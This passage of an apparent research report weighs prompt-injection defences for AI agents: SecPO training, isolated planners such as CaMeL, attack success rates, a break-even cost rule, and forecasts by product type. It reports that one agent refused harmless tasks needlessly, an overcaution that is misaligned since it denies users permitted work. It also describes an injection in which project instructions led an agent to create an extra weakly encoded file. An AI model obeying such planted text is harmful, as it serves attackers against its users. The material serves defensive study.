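Every task in AgentDyn requires a change of plan, and CaMeL solved none of them. The model solved 43 of the 60 tasks both before and after SecPO training. Training may still have changed which tasks it solved, and 60 tasks are too few to rule out a drop of several percentage points, but any drop is far smaller than CaMeL's.

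This weakens the case for isolation because q in the break-even rule includes only harms that isolation would prevent and the alternative would not. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a serious attack, and each successful attack costs $10,000. If attacks succeed 81.3% of the time, isolating the planner saves an average of $8.13 per task, which justifies a penalty of up to 81 points on a $10 task. If a trained model already limits the success rate to 8.8%, isolation saves 88 cents and justifies a penalty of less than 9 points. A penalty of 13.4 points would be acceptable only in the first case. The attack rate is invented, and both success rates were measured against attackers who had 800 attempts, which few real attackers would get.

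SecPO can't guarantee, as a correctly enforced isolated design can, that no text from an attacker will add a step. The 8.8% comes from one method of attack, which succeeded in seven of 80 cases, and a better method could succeed more often. Such figures can be misleading. Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all the standard attacks on AgentDojo but failed in 78.8% of cases when attackers could adapt. If a new attack succeeded against SecPO 50% of the time, isolation would again be worth a penalty of up to 50 points in the example above.

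The remaining attacks usually presented the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the job. In one case, a project's instructions said the tests would pass only if the agent created an extra file using a weak method of encoding data. The model created the file and also completed the user's task. The average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo rose from $5.92 against the original model to $34.90, but that would not deter someone who hoped to steal $10,000.

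SecPO also depends on the software marking which text is untrusted. Chen and colleagues turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning for their main tests. They consider making a model follow instructions in untrusted text only when those instructions agree with the user's request an open problem. The earlier example, "do what Maria asks in her email", requires this ability.

Training agents to resist injection can also reduce their success by making them refuse harmless tasks, even when they have full feedback. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 solved 70.0% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and they attribute much of its lower score to needless refusals.

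Developers can combine the two approaches. A trained model can serve as the planner in Chrome's design or as the quarantined model in an isolated design. Chen and colleagues recommend several layers of protection and point out that restricted computing environments that seemed to offer guarantees have also failed.

### Forecasts by kind of product

The product designs above are observations. The forecasts that follow are inferences from them, from the measured penalties and from the break-even rule.

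*Coding agents* will probably keep full feedback because their users notice failures quickly, can reverse many mistakes, and often work on code they trust. To save money, developers may let agents run fewer tests, which Lin and colleagues found lowers their success rate only slightly, or have a program process bulky results before the agent sees them. If attacks through public code and documentation became common and expensive, developers would have a reason to hide that outside text from agents, but little reason to hide the output of a company's own tests.

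Browser agents will probably continue to let the planner read pages while isolated models check its actions. On the desktop, NOVA's planner retained only 28% of Claude's solved tasks in a single attempt, and few customers would accept such a loss. If new planners reduced the loss to a few percentage points, isolating the planner could become worthwhile for purchases and payments, where one mistake is expensive. But isolation would add too little if training made planners fully resistant to prompt injection.

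Developers' choices are harder to predict for *personal agents*, because both the risks and the benefits of full feedback are large. These agents handle mail, money and passwords, but users also give them open-ended requests that are difficult to plan in advance. OpenAI offers some network features even though it says in *Elevated Risk labels* that the industry has not yet fully dealt with their risks. The most likely change is that developers will hide more individual values from agents, as OpenAI has done with passwords, and require separate checks before an agent sends or spends anything. They would go further if courts or lawmakers made them pay for harm to people who do not use the product.

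*Agents for organizations with sensitive data* are the best candidates for an isolated planner. One leak could badly hurt a hospital or bank, and much of their work follows a known procedure, so planning in advance should hurt performance less. Most of the production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had already laid out their agents' tasks in advance. There is also some demand for stricter settings. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes an option against prompt injection for the small number of users who might need it. If Prudentia's results with GPT-5 hold in real offices, these organizations' agents could be more secure and ask for approval less often while completing as many tasks.

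Agents that search or process large amounts of data will probably see a smaller share of their raw results, because filtering already saves money without lowering accuracy. Of the forecasts in this section, this one depends least on security. It would be wrong if models became so cheap to run that developers no longer cared how much text the models read, or if filtering often removed something the model needed.
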